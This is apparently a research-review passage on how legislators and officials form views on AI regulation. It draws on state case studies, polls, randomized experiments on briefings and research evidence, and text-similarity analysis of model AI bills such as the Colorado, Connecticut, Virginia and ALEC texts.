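Because email surveys reflect only the people who answer them, Jacobson and colleagues also used hearings, floor debates and votes to follow four AI laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four triggers that can turn a new subject into a party fight: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the bill becomes attached to.

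In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial overcame opposition by changing how they defined the problem. They first argued that the software could be racially biased and wanted proof that it was not. A Republican opponent denied that the systems considered race or nationality, and a defense lawyers' representative said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued for transparency instead: "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box." The legislature dropped the requirement to prove freedom from bias and passed the bill unanimously.

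Jeff Clayton, who pushed hardest for transparency, ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds. Software that lets more defendants go home without bail threatens their business, so an industry that stood to lose from AI helped a Republican legislature regulate it. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union testified about a 2017 lawsuit against the state over Medicaid decisions that relied partly on algorithms, which interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. The example moved the debate away from crime and toward the government's use of technology.

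Illinois shows that legislators' support for regulating AI can depend on the type of rule. In 2019 the legislature required employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyze video interviews. A Republican called it a "good personal protection bill," and it passed with support from both parties. Two years later an amendment required employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican who supported it described it as "dipping our toe in the water," but a small group of Republicans still voted against it.

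Some of the agreement in 2019 may have been shallow, with legislators voting the same way but hoping for opposite results. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that Republicans accepted notification partly because it was a light burden and gave AI hiring tools a kind of official approval, and that Democrats accepted it as a first step toward stronger rules. One Democrat worried at the time that notification would give employers cover while doing nothing about discrimination.

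In 2021, Colorado passed a bill about discrimination in insurance pricing on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, the state passed a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. Police witnesses were divided. Some Republicans voted for the bill, including some who had fought the insurance bill most loudly.

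The researchers attribute part of the difference to the policy area. Policing usually divides the parties, but the 2022 bill combined it with schools. The researchers call this **subsystem shopping**, in which sponsors attach a new issue to whichever policy area has the most favorable politics. Sponsors can do this only while nobody has settled what kind of issue AI is.

The comparison can't show which trigger mattered most, because the two Colorado bills differed in all four respects. It also covers only bills that became law, so if party conflict stopped other AI bills in committee, the triggers may be stronger than these cases suggest. The cases do show that a sponsor can help bring about agreement among legislators.

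### Polls of members and staff, 2023 to 2026

More recent surveys of state and national legislators are mostly short polls, and several have very few respondents. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 40 of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered six anonymous questions on March 2, 2026. Most said they used AI in their legislative work. Only 3 percent thought people should avoid it, and 10 percent saw it mainly as a threat to jobs, but 38 percent were undecided about whether government should use it more.

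Among the Ohio Democrats, 73 percent wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7 percent wanted the states to do it. Among the Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 40 percent state regulation, and 8 percent no regulation. The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so 73 percent of the Democrats would be 11 people and 40 percent of the Republicans would be ten. So few answers are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that Ohio Republicans were simply following the White House, which wanted a single federal approach. State legislators have an obvious interest in keeping power in the states.

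In May 2023, the polling company YouGov conducted a larger survey, of 108 British members of Parliament, for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent were optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Only 6 percent believed that existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The Conservative government had just decided to leave AI to those regulators, but its own members had about as little confidence in them as the opposition did. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* put the figure at 7 percent among Conservatives and 6 percent among Labour members. In debates, by contrast, governing parties tend to sound more positive about AI than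 the opposition.

In Washington, pollsters mostly question staff, who are easier to reach than members and often do the members' work. A CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides found 57 percent in favor of a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Another 37 percent wanted federal regulation only, the approach President Trump favored. Republican women favored the combination more than any other group, at 77 percent, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. Here too, many people who worked for the president's party did not share his position when they could answer privately.

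In Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, senior aides reported what their bosses wanted, which is secondhand evidence of what members think. The same series also reports aides' own predictions. In *The Canvass 2025* (2025), 25 percent expected Congress to override state AI rules in 2026, including 38 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats. By April 2026, 11 percent expected a federal AI framework to pass in that Congress, according to *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The two questions differ too much to measure a decline, but both results suggest that most senior aides expected little action from Congress. A member risks little by endorsing a bill that nobody expects to pass, which is a reason to be careful with public positions from that period.

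The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. AI may therefore become a shared source of officials' views. Officials who ask the same few chatbots similar questions will often get similar answers, and an observer who sees them agree could wrongly conclude that they reached their views independently.

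### Asking the same people twice

None of these surveys can show an individual official changing their mind. Hatz and colleagues drew separate samples in 2022 and 2023, and they state that the study was not a **panel survey**, which would have questioned the same people repeatedly.

Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent among local officials, but the surveys used separate samples, so they cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. If the same 100 people had been surveyed twice, the rise could have come from 18 of them becoming supporters while nobody else moved. It could also have come from all 44 who had not supported regulation coming to support it while 26 former supporters stopped, so that 70 of the 100 changed their minds. The first case would look like a steady response to events, and the second like a group of people with hardly any settled opinion.

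A panel could also help separate the explanations for agreement. If researchers knew each member's views before and after a briefing, a leader's speech or a public alarm, they could check whether members who attended the briefing changed their views more than those who didn't, or whether a party's members changed theirs only after its leader had spoken. They could also distinguish members who had become worried from those who had been worried all along.

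Researchers do not appear to have published such a panel on officials' views of AI in any country, though Hatz and colleagues call for one. Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staff six times in 2025, but does not say in its description of the method that the same people answered each time. A panel would be hard to run because legislators lose elections, staff change jobs, and people who know that a survey on AI will come back in six months may start reading about AI. If a panel began with the 129 offices that answered Jacobson and colleagues, and half of the remaining offices dropped out before each new round, about 32 would be left in the third.

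## Experiments on legislators and other officials

Asking the same officials twice would show who changed their minds, but not whether a briefing caused the change, because officials choose which briefings to attend. Suppose that 20 of 100 legislators already worry about AI and would sign a public warning, while the other 80 would not. An advocate offers everyone a briefing, and 15 of the worried legislators and 5 of the others accept. Even if the briefing changes nobody's mind, 75 percent of those who attended will sign the warning, against about 6 percent of those who stayed away. A campaign therefore can't tell whether its briefings persuaded anyone by counting signatures from the people it briefed.

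If the advocate invites people at random, about a fifth of each group will be worried from the start. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the invitation must be the cause. Some people will decline, so researchers compare everyone who was invited, including those who declined, with everyone who wasn't.

Random assignment also lets researchers observe how legislators respond to information without first asking how much they understand. This is useful because legislators are more willing to accept information than to admit what they don't know, as Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, noticed while working inside a state legislature for two years.

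### Emails about AI to state legislators

Before Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Schiff and Schiff applied this method to AI in an email experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

The emails came in six versions. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the organization and linked to its website. Each of these three kinds had one version that emphasized technological competition and one that emphasized ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

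Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of offices had engaged with the control email, 13.4 percent would have engaged with a story. The researchers interpret stories and expert information as equally effective, which surprised them because many people expect legislators to rely heavily on expertise on technical subjects.

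Legislators also engaged with the ethics frame as readily as with the economic competition frame, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. A briefer in 2021 could therefore have interested a Republican office in wrongful arrests or a Democratic office in the contest with China.

Legislatures with longer sessions and more staff engaged much more, as did legislators from states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff randomized the emails but not the states, so these two results are only correlations. A state with a large, professional legislature may also have more technology companies, for example. Schiff and Schiff still see a dilemma for anyone trying to inform legislators cheaply, because the legislatures with the least access to information were the hardest to reach.

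A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, wanted to see more, not that anyone's beliefs changed. An office that planned to oppose AI regulation had as much reason to read the fact sheet as one that planned to propose it. The experiment therefore tests whether briefers can get officials' attention, which they need before they can persuade anyone.

Experiments on other topics have measured legislators' support for a policy, with more mixed results for stories. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) showed 496 state legislators different messages about food deserts, areas where healthy food is hard to buy. The messages told the story of either an individual or a community, with or without a map of how common the problem was. The map appeared to matter only when it came with an individual's story. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state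 legislators' support for early childcare policies. A story that gets an email about AI opened could also leave the reader less sympathetic to what the sender wants.

### Briefings on randomly chosen bills

Zelizer measured whether legislators cosponsored a bill, which is closer to a commitment. The state legislature, which Zelizer does not name, had part-time members and little staff. While interning for the Veterans Caucus, an informal group of members, Zelizer selected 16 bills on veterans' affairs and 76 of the 99 House members, then randomly chose four of the bills for each of the 76.

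Zelizer met the members one at a time, handed each a one-page report on each of the four bills, and talked through the problem, the cost and the change in the law. One of the bills would have stopped military training courses from counting toward the credit limit on a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The reports named each bill's sponsors, and Zelizer made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 members agreed to meet, and Zelizer briefed 74 in person. Since each member heard about four bills and not the other twelve, Zelizer could compare how the same person acted on bills they had been briefed on and bills they had not.

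| | Without a briefing | With a briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored, all 16 bills | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Cosponsored the one flawed bill | 78% | 62% |
| Voted for the flawed bill | 93% | 76% |

The overall rise was 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. The briefings probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

The flawed bill contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill, and Zelizer's briefings covered it critically. Briefed members were less likely to support it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. This is one bill and 76 people, and Zelizer singled it out only after the experiment had begun. But the result suggests that members paid attention to what the briefing said, rather than supporting any bill that was explained to them.

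Another comparison suggests that the briefings did more than make members aware that a bill existed. The effect was 5.8 points for bills that reached the House floor, which everyone would have heard about anyway, and 5.2 points for the others.

### Officemates

Most members of this legislature share an office suite and can largely choose their officemates, which let Zelizer test whether members copy colleagues they trust. If Zelizer briefed only one of two officemates on a bill, the other could learn the briefing's contents only from that colleague or by finding the same facts elsewhere. Comparing these unbriefed members with those whose officemates were also unbriefed shows how much of the effect passed between officemates.

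Zelizer applied this comparison to the first experiment and to a repeat the following year, in which more members sat near a briefed colleague. The two experiments together gave more than 2,000 observations. Having a briefed officemate was nearly 80 percent as effective as receiving the briefing oneself. For example, if 100 members with unbriefed officemates each received a briefing on a bill, the bill would gain about five cosponsors from the briefed members and about four from their officemates.

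Zelizer also reports in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* that cues, on average, added to what members learned from other sources instead of replacing it. The influence appeared only on bills that reached the floor, not on those that died in committee. Members seem to look to a colleague only when they will soon have to vote.

Earlier experiments had found little copying of this kind. One used the lottery that assigns offices in the US Congress and detected no consequential influence between members with neighboring offices. The results probably differ because the lottery placed those members near each other by chance, while Zelizer's officemates were often friends from neighboring districts. If so, members follow the colleagues they would have chosen to ask, and physical closeness matters much less. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*,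 concludes that legislators' positions are linked and that political scientists should study legislatures as groups of interdependent people.

Zelizer can't tell how briefed members influenced their officemates. A briefed member may have explained the bill, passing on what they learned. Or the officemate may have seen the member's name on the list of cosponsors and added their own, as in an information cascade. Either way, the record lists two cosponsors, and both signed on because of one meeting with an intern.

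In a third experiment, Zelizer studied discussion among colleagues from both parties. Members of a Bipartisan Freshman Caucus drew bills at random to discuss at their meetings. On bills they did not discuss, members were less likely to support a sponsor from the other party than an equally ideologically close sponsor from their own, which Zelizer calls a "partisan penalty." Discussion nearly eliminated this penalty. The gains in cosponsorship were unexpectedly largest across party lines, and Zelizer tentatively suggests this is because members know less about the other party's bills. Discussion also raised support in floor votes, though bills that reach the floor usually pass easily, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

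### Mayors and research findings

Zelizer observed what legislators did but did not ask what they believed. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that measured both beliefs and actions in Brazilian local governments, run with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities.

In the beliefs experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated on a tablet how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer tickets to see the result of one real study, chosen at random from four. They knew only the study's location and size. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. Most received the result whatever they offered, and then gave a new estimate.

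Hjort and colleagues describe the change with a simple rule:

new estimate = (1 − π) × old estimate + π × study's result

Here π is the weight that the official gives to the study, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting its result. The average was about one third, so a mayor who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then learned that a study had found 0.1 would typically have settled on 0.3.

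Officials varied widely around this average. Twenty-eight percent did not change their estimate, 43 percent moved part of the way toward the study's result, 13 percent went past it, and 15 percent moved in the opposite direction. Some of this variation is an artifact of the tablet, which accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. This hid small changes and made others look bigger than they were.

The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than the sample sizes warranted. One American study had 4,667 participants and another, from Michigan, had 123. Under some simplifying assumptions, a careful reasoner would give the larger study about 38 times as much weight relative to their prior estimate. The mayors gave it about five times as much. They gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than studies from the United States.

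Hjort and colleagues compare their results with those of Vivalt and Coville, who gave a hypothetical study to people attending a World Bank workshop on evaluating programs. Many of those participants also ignored the evidence, and they too gave its precision less weight than they should have. But the workshop participants responded more to good news about a program than to bad news, which would leave them too optimistic. The Brazilian officials did not do this, and on average they did not favor findings that agreed with what they already thought.

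The adoption experiment tested whether evidence changes what governments do. Of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. An instructor described trials of such letters and showed a template. In one trial in Peru, simple reminders had raised compliance by 10 percent. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended.

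Surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, so the effect could be quite small. Most invited mayors did not attend, so inviting mayors raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points on average.

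The information also spread from the mayors whom Hjort and colleagues had invited to local tax officials, who gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect if their mayor had attended. The printed summary that the mayors took home probably helped.

It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Some may only have learned that reminder letters existed, though a third of municipalities already used them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. This is a serious gap for understanding how views on AI spread, because the experiment can't distinguish officials who followed the evidence from those who trusted the organization that presented it.

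### Prior ideology

Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, studied zoning and home foreclosures, which, unlike tax reminders, divide left from right. In national surveys of American municipal officials, they described how other cities had handled these problems and offered the officials a chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology predisposed them against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn from other cities' experience with it.

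Butler and colleagues reduced this reluctance by telling officials that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. They also found that officials who would normally favor the policy were less willing to learn from a community run by the other party. The study measured interest in reading more about a described policy, which, like the clicks in Schiff and Schiff, comes well before any decision. That interest still matters because officials can't be persuaded by evidence they decline to read.

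Everyone in Zelizer's experiment accepted the briefing, but its effect still varied with members' sympathy for the sponsor. Zelizer measured sympathy by how often a member had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average score, briefings raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. Among members with the lowest scores, briefings made almost no difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because Zelizer could not assign sympathy at random.

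The findings that mayors weighed studies evenhandedly and that legislators responded only to friendly sponsors can be reconciled. The mayors gave private estimates, while the legislators had to put their names to a bill. Zelizer suggests that members cosponsor a bill only when their opinion of it passes some threshold. If a briefing improves everyone's opinion of a bill by the same amount, only those who were already close to signing will sign. The public record would then show a widening gap in cosponsorship between the two sides, even though both had learned the same thing and reacted in the same way.

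Officials' public positions may not show changes in their private views. Legislators who stay silent after a briefing on AI may be unmoved, or they may be more worried but not enough to say so. A single dramatic event could lead many of the more worried legislators to speak out at once, and observers would mistake this for a sudden change of mind.

### From tax letters and routine bills to AI

The researchers mostly avoided controversial subjects. Zelizer did so to keep an experiment from altering contested laws, and Hjort and colleagues wanted a policy that was cheap and easy to adopt. Their results therefore come from the kind of issue on which information is most likely to have an effect. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a subject as prominent as Obamacare.

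Veterans' bills also had unusually few advocates. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on the subject, so an intern's one-page report had little competition. State legislators in 2021 probably heard from few advocates on AI as well, and Schiff and Schiff's better results in states new to the subject are consistent with this. Members of Congress in 2026 hear from AI companies, advocacy groups and think tanks, so one more briefing should have less effect.

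The type of claim matters too. Hjort and colleagues could tell mayors that reminder letters had raised tax payments in several randomized trials. Some claims about AI can also be tested, such as whether a hiring program rejects more women than equally qualified men, or whether a model can break into a test network. Forecasts that AI will escape human control aren't based on trials, so officials can't easily decide how much weight to give them. The mayors judged precision poorly even when the tablet showed them a study's size. Officials hearing forecasts will probably rely more on who is speaking and on what their colleagues think.

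For that reason, the officemate result is the one most likely to hold for AI. Members copied trusted colleagues on veterans' bills whose summaries were a page long. They have more reason to do so on AI, which few of them understand, at least when they have to take a position. Congress rarely holds floor votes on AI, but a reporter's question after an alarming news story may have the same effect, since members also have to answer it that day.

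At the rate in Zelizer's experiment, gaining one cosponsor takes roughly 19 briefings, so gaining 25 would take more than 460, in a Congress of 535 voting members. Influence between colleagues might halve that number. Dozens of members declared their alarm within days in September 2026, and ordinary briefings delivered that week are unlikely to account for it. A warning from an insider may persuade far better than an intern's summary, and talking to a reporter commits a member to less than cosponsoring does. The members may also have been briefed for years and needed only an occasion to speak publicly.

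Party could matter more for AI now than it did when Schiff and Schiff sent their emails. As AI laws become associated with one party, Butler and colleagues' results imply that members of the other will grow less willing even to read about them. The results also show that opponents of a policy are easier to interest in it when their own party has adopted it somewhere, so a Republican legislator who would ignore a safety law from a Democratic state may read about a similar one from a Republican state.

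A lasting effect may not be an advantage for briefings on AI. Brazilian mayors were still sending reminder letters up to two years after the session, and the letters presumably still worked. Officials who remember an AI briefing two years later will be describing systems that companies have since replaced.

A group that briefs legislators about AI could learn much more about the effect of its briefings with little extra work. When more members ask for a briefing than its staff can see at once, it could choose the order by lottery. After briefing some members but before briefing the rest, it could ask all of them confidentially how likely they think various dangers are. The members still waiting would be as interested as those already briefed, so a difference in their answers would show how the briefing had changed beliefs.

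## Bills copied from one legislature to another

Legislators who borrow another state's bill often copy whole sentences of it into the dated public record. This makes copied bills easier to trace than views picked up from colleagues, which usually leave no record. Many of the copied sentences come from a **model bill**, a template law that an interest group, think tank or working group writes for legislators to introduce.

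Legislators who copy a bill can also copy its mistakes. In 2014 Missouri's governor, Jay Nixon, vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. Lawmakers had copied the error from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that drafts bills for state legislators (Hansen, Jansa and Gray 2018, *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*).

### Measuring copied text

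Most copying is harder to spot, so researchers compare bills by computer. Hansen and colleagues used **cosine similarity**, a technique from plagiarism detection. A program turns each bill into a word vector, which is a list of how many times each word appears, and then measures how closely two lists match:

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the first and second bills. A score of 1 means the bills use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common.

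Take two clauses. Clause A is "The employer shall notify the applicant." Clause B is "The employer shall notify the agency and the applicant." The program first drops very common words such as "the" and "and", which leaves these counts:

| | employer | shall | notify | applicant | agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clause B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 4, and the square roots are √4 and √5, so the score is 4 / (2 × 2.24), or 0.89.

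The method ignores word order, so it gives "The employer shall notify the applicant" and "The applicant shall notify the employer" a perfect similarity score of 1, even though the duty has moved to the other party. Hansen and colleagues also removed numbers before comparing bills, so a state that copied a law and multiplied its fines by ten would appear to have changed nothing.

Other researchers align the sentences themselves. They count what they would have to delete and insert to turn one sentence into the other:

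match = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / combined length

Software usually counts characters, but this example counts whole words for simplicity. Turning clause A into clause B takes three insertions, and the two clauses have 15 words in total, so they match by 80 percent. Turning clause A into its reverse takes two deletions and two insertions over 12 words, so they match by only 67 percent. Alignment therefore detects the reversal that cosine similarity misses.

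Neither score shows which bill came first. A fairly high score doesn't prove copying either, since laws on the same subject share a vocabulary. In Hansen and colleagues' data, the average law scored 63 out of 100 against the most similar earlier law from another state. A high score can also hide an important change. Oklahoma's 2011 law on the use of deadly force in self-defense scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, although Oklahoma had extended the protection to people at work.

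### Legislatures with fewer resources copy more

Hansen and colleagues applied the method to nearly 400 state laws on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They compared each law with those of every state that had adopted the policy earlier and kept the highest score. They then checked whether the score depended on the legislature's professionalism, a measure that combines staff budgets, session length and legislators' pay.

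Less professional legislatures copied more. After adjusting for other influences, the model predicted that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score 14 to 21 points lower than one in New Hampshire, which has the least. Staff spending seemed to be the main reason. An extra $100,000 a year in staff spending per legislator went with a score about four or five points lower. But in a second statistical model, which suited the data better, that estimate was no longer reliably different from zero, and Hansen and colleagues call the staff finding suggestive. Shipan and Volden similarly found that smaller cities imitated more.

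Scores were about nine points higher where an interest group had circulated a model bill. A state could have taken the wording from the model or from another state that had used it, and the scores don't distinguish between these cases.

### Which AI bills share text

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University looked for copying in AI bills and released their results in January 2026. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025) analyzed 1,804 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, 240 of them federal and the rest from the states. The report compared texts sentence by sentence. It counted a bill as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences, each at least ten words long, matched the bill by 80 percent or more.

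| Model bill | Similar bills | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| A template reportedly written by Workday, which sells human resources software | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, by ALEC | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

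The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security. The ACLU had endorsed that bill, so it was studying the spread of a text it favored.

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4 percent, resembled any of the three templates. This is a low estimate of copying. Pham and colleagues compared the bills with the templates, not with each other, so a bill that one state took from another would not count unless it resembled a template. They examined only the latest version of each bill, and amendments may have removed copied sentences. They also cut bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI terms.

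These choices may explain a disagreement over Connecticut. In 2024 the news site The Record reported that six state bills resembled Workday's template. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed this and found another similar bill in Oklahoma, but Connecticut's bill fell below their threshold.

Four of the 12 bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee text date from 2023, but the committee did not release its text until that December. The committee may have borrowed from some of those bills, or it and the bills' drafters may have drawn on older drafts. Matches with Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have deterred legislators, though their 2025 data cover only three and a half months.

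### Money, party and the economy

Similar bills can also come from similar states. In a Brookings Institution study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for what the most active states had in common. They used 385 bills, with at least one from every state. They describe the sample in one place as covering January 2023 through October 2025 and in another as covering the 2025 session. Either way it is selective, since legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 alone.

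Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions that go with a high or low number of bills. States with many bills tended to be Democratic-leaning with younger populations, or to have high incomes and a Democratic governor. States with few bills tended to have Republican-leaning voters, or older populations combined with either low incomes or a Republican governor. The researchers conclude that states face a material barrier (a lack of money and administrative capacity) and an ideological barrier (a distrust of regulation).

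A model bill should do much more to overcome a poor state's lack of resources than a legislator's ideological objections, because it saves the cost of drafting but gives a skeptic no new reason to regulate. Ideology also seems to affect which bills are introduced more than which become law. Democrats introduced more than 75 percent of the AI bills that Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked for *The State of State AI*, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that became law. Republicans' bills more often dealt with government use of AI or protected companies from liability.

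In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied the period from 2018 to 2022, when states enacted only 27 of 181 AI bills. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that lawmakers did not want to seem to favor a technology that might destroy jobs. The unemployment result may have another explanation, since unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The inflation result is based on only a handful of yearly numbers, because the study used the same national rate for every state.

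The researchers also tested directly whether AI laws spread from state to state. A state was no more likely to adopt one if a neighboring or ideologically similar state had already done so. With so few laws, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Ideology mattered most in votes on consumer protection bills, such as those against discrimination by algorithms, which conservative legislators were less likely to support. Even after adjusting for ideology, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican. Votes on other AI bills, mostly about economic development, showed no clear party pattern. By 2022 the average AI vote divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects, a trend that Jacobson and colleagues also described.

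### One family of bills: Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia

In late 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states and both parties signed an open letter on the website of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. They belonged to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group and wrote that they had been working together since 2022. They agreed that AI policy should build on strong privacy laws, that people should know when AI makes an important decision about them, and that humans should be able to oversee such decisions. They planned to publish draft model bills by January 2025, but warned that a model bill written by some members "does not imply endorsement by any other member."

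Three of the signers sponsored versions of the same law: James Maroney in Connecticut, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado and Michelle Lopes Maldonado in Virginia. Each bill set rules for "high-risk" AI that makes or shapes "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Maroney's bill came first, early in 2024, and Colorado passed a similar one that May.

| Bill | Main approach | What happened |
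|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 | Broad duties for high-risk AI, later cut back mainly to transparency | Failed in 2024. The state Senate passed the narrower version in 2025, but it did not become law |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments, disclosure | Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. Legislators postponed it, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect |
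| Virginia HB 2094 | A similar framework for high-risk AI | The legislature passed it, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, documentation and consumer rights | Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

When Polis signed the 2024 law, he warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime." Attempts to rewrite it in 2025 failed, and legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The legislature replaced the law within weeks. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and the same lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed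 and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, called the first law "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

No state enacted a comparable law in 2025, but parts of the Colorado law spread, its definitions more than its obligations. Gluck and colleagues found that the definitions, particularly of "high-risk" and "consequential decisions," influenced laws in Utah and Montana, and that the law's structure influenced laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. Republicans control all five legislatures. Connecticut added impact assessments for some automated decisions to its privacy law.

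### ALEC's model bill

ALEC finalized its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024, three months after Polis signed the Colorado law, which has nearly the opposite purpose. Under the model act, a company that wants to try out an AI product can apply to the state for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes some rules for a set time and a limited number of users. The state is supposed to learn from this trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, which rules it needs.

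The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says ALEC's model appears to have influenced several states, and Texas created a sandbox in 2025. Utah, however, enacted a law with a program of this kind in March 2024, five months before ALEC finished its text. Pham and colleagues find that a Utah bill resembles ALEC's model, but the most likely explanation is that ALEC drew on Utah.

ALEC also promotes a "right to compute," which limits the government's power to restrict the use of computers and AI. Montana was the first state to enact one, with SB 212 in 2025. The law bars restrictions without a "compelling government interest" and also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. It is one of the two laws in which Gluck and colleagues detect Colorado's definitions, so it contains ideas from both families.

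Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had signed the multistate group's letter. Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, a fellow Republican, had also signed it. He first proposed a bill much like Colorado's and then passed the narrower law with the sandbox. Membership in the group gave legislators access to the same drafts and colleagues, but they passed quite different laws.

### Contagion or consensus

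*AI Policy Contagion*, written in early 2026, warns that the worst ideas among more than 1,500 state bills are "spreading rapidly." It comes from R Street, the think tank whose representative had argued at House hearings for curbing state AI laws. Its main example is Colorado's approach, which legislators also proposed in Texas and South Carolina while Colorado was trying to retreat from it. The paper also points out that New York followed California in regulating the companies that build the most advanced models, and that the AI "Bill of Rights" proposed by Florida's governor inspired one in Louisiana.

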